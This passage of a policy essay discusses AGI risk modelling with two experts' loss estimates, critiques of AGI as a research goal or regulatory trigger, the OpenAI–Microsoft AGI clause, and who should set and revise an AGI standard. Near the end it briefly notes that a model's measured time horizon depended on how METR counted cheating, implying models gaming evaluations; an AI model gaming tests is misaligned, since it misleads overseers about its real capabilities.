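Expert A thinks the model would add $5 million in losses and Expert B thinks it would add $35 million, although both saw the same 60% score. The score affects the answer only through what the experts believe it means for real attacks, because it isn't itself part of the multiplication.

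If restricting the model would cost $20 million and prevent all the extra losses, the restriction is worthwhile by B's estimate but not by A's. A regulator who averaged the two estimates would get $20 million, the break-even point, and might never learn how far apart the experts were.

The table shows where they disagree, which makes the disagreement less damaging. If police records later show that the number of groups hasn't grown, B can correct that estimate and keep the other. B's expected loss then falls to $30 million, and the added loss falls from $35 million to $20 million. People who argue over whether a model is "high risk" rarely find out so precisely what they disagree about.

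The model accounts only for what people put into it. Both experts assume that businesses defend themselves as they did before, though some might use the same AI to repair their systems. The $500,000 might cover lost sales but not the harm to a patient whose treatment was delayed because the business supplied a clinic. Discrimination is hard to price, and there are no past cases for estimating the chance of an AI takeover. Risk models therefore work best for frequent, countable harms, while for rare catastrophes they mainly record what experts believe.

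### No AGI standard

Blili-Hamelin and fifteen co-authors argued in 2025 that researchers should stop treating AGI as their main goal. They describe six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse. One is the illusion of consensus, in which people use the same word and wrongly assume they agree. Another is "generality debt", in which people point to a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. They recommend more specific goals, a variety of goals and approaches, and more say for people outside the field.

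Their argument is about a research goal, not a measuring scale, so it doesn't apply directly to a shared standard. Someone can measure how close AI is to AGI without wanting it, as doctors count infections without wanting more of them. But the example of the law schools shows how easily a measure can become a goal. The authors also admit that they can't rule out a better account of AGI that avoids the traps. If the field must have one overarching goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. People disagree about that at least as much as they do about AGI, though researchers can often check whether a particular tool helps its users.

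The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny that AGI is a milestone. They don't expect any single level of capability to have sudden effects, because new technology takes time to spread. RAND's review cites their work among the research on American factories, where productivity rose across whole sectors two to four decades after electricity was first used. The review also notes that software spreads much faster, and that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Slow adoption is more reassuring about jobs than about misuse, since a single group of attackers can use a technology before the rest of the economy adopts it.

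The case against using AGI as a trigger for safety rules is stronger than the case against measuring it. *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) reports that policymakers and experts, including two members of Congress, met that month and broadly agreed that increasingly capable AI could pose serious risks even though the concept of AGI is contested. It adds that these risks don't depend on a single milestone. RAND's review likewise warns that dangerous capabilities may appear before AGI under any definition. It suggests that governments reconsider their plans if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it automates more than half of AI research, and neither trigger requires a definition of AGI.

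Safety law works well without an AGI standard, but people would go on using the word and would have little help in assessing claims about it. When OpenAI's president announced in September 2026 that the AGI era had begun, a journalist without a standard could have reported only that some experts disagreed. If Congress funded the commission's AGI programme, officials would need to know what they were buying.

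### Who should set the standard

Aguilera Briones proposes that anyone who is thinking of adopting a definition, such as Google DeepMind's, first ask these questions:

- Who wrote it?
- Who gains or loses from the verdict?
- Who decides whether a system has met it?
- Can outsiders check that decision or appeal against it?
- Who can change the definition, and do they have to disclose the changes?

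He applies them to the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft. Public accounts indicate that, under the terms from 2019, OpenAI decided whether it had reached AGI, even though the answer affected its own obligations. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any AGI announcement. In April 2026 they changed the terms again, and the remaining payments no longer depended on technological milestones. The companies haven't explained why, so we can't conclude that the AGI clause was unworkable. But within seven years they had changed first who decided whether OpenAI had reached AGI, and then how much that decision mattered.

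A small country that adopts somebody else's definition usually can't renegotiate it the way two large companies can renegotiate a contract. Aguilera Briones cites an index of nineteen Latin American countries that together receive about 1.12% of the world's investment in AI, although they produce around 6.6% of its economic output. He accepts that shared definitions save small states money and make results comparable across borders, and he doesn't think every country should write its own standard. But he wants each country to have enough expertise to challenge a shared standard, refuse revisions to it or stop using it, which is much cheaper than building a leading AI model.

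The audit deserves some caution because it comes from a preprint by a single author, who chose the definitions, scored them and judged how well his method worked. He acknowledges that nobody has tested whether other people would reach the same results, and that wider adoption would help his career. These limitations matter more for his scores than for the five questions, which work like a conflict-of-interest form and are useful even if two readers draw different conclusions from the answers.

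Giving affected people a say, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want, would go further than an audit. They argued in 2024 that if only large companies shape the vision of AGI, power rather than legitimacy will decide whose values win. The obvious objection is that a bus driver with no scientific training can't say whether a virology test is too easy, and may not be allowed to see the questions. In 2025 they accepted that technical complexity makes participation difficult, but argued that working through it can reveal problems experts hadn't expected. For example, people who use a companion app every day might point out that users suffer most when the company suddenly changes the app's personality, which no laboratory test would measure.

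Dividing the work answers much of the objection. A panel that includes affected people could choose which harms the standard covers and how much evidence should trigger action, and specialists could design and run the tests. The two jobs can't be fully separated, because technical choices can involve value judgments. For example, one model's time horizon was about 11 hours or more than 270, depending on how METR counted cheating. Specialists should bring choices that important back to the panel and show it the results under each option.

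Participation can also become a formality if a company picks the panel's members or a ministry ignores them. Aguilera Briones warns that moving control from a foreign laboratory to a government ministry or a favoured national company only changes who has captured the standard, so his five questions apply to the panel too.

Whoever sets the standard will also have to revise it, and even a fair revision makes new results harder to compare with old ones. ARC-AGI's designers made a harder second version of their puzzles and explained publicly why, but results on the two versions aren't directly comparable. The same problem would arise with an AGI standard each time models became too capable for its tests. The standard-setter could announce changes in advance, apply them only to later results, and test some models on both versions for a year or two. Developers would then know which rules applied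 to them, and researchers could still compare new models with old ones.
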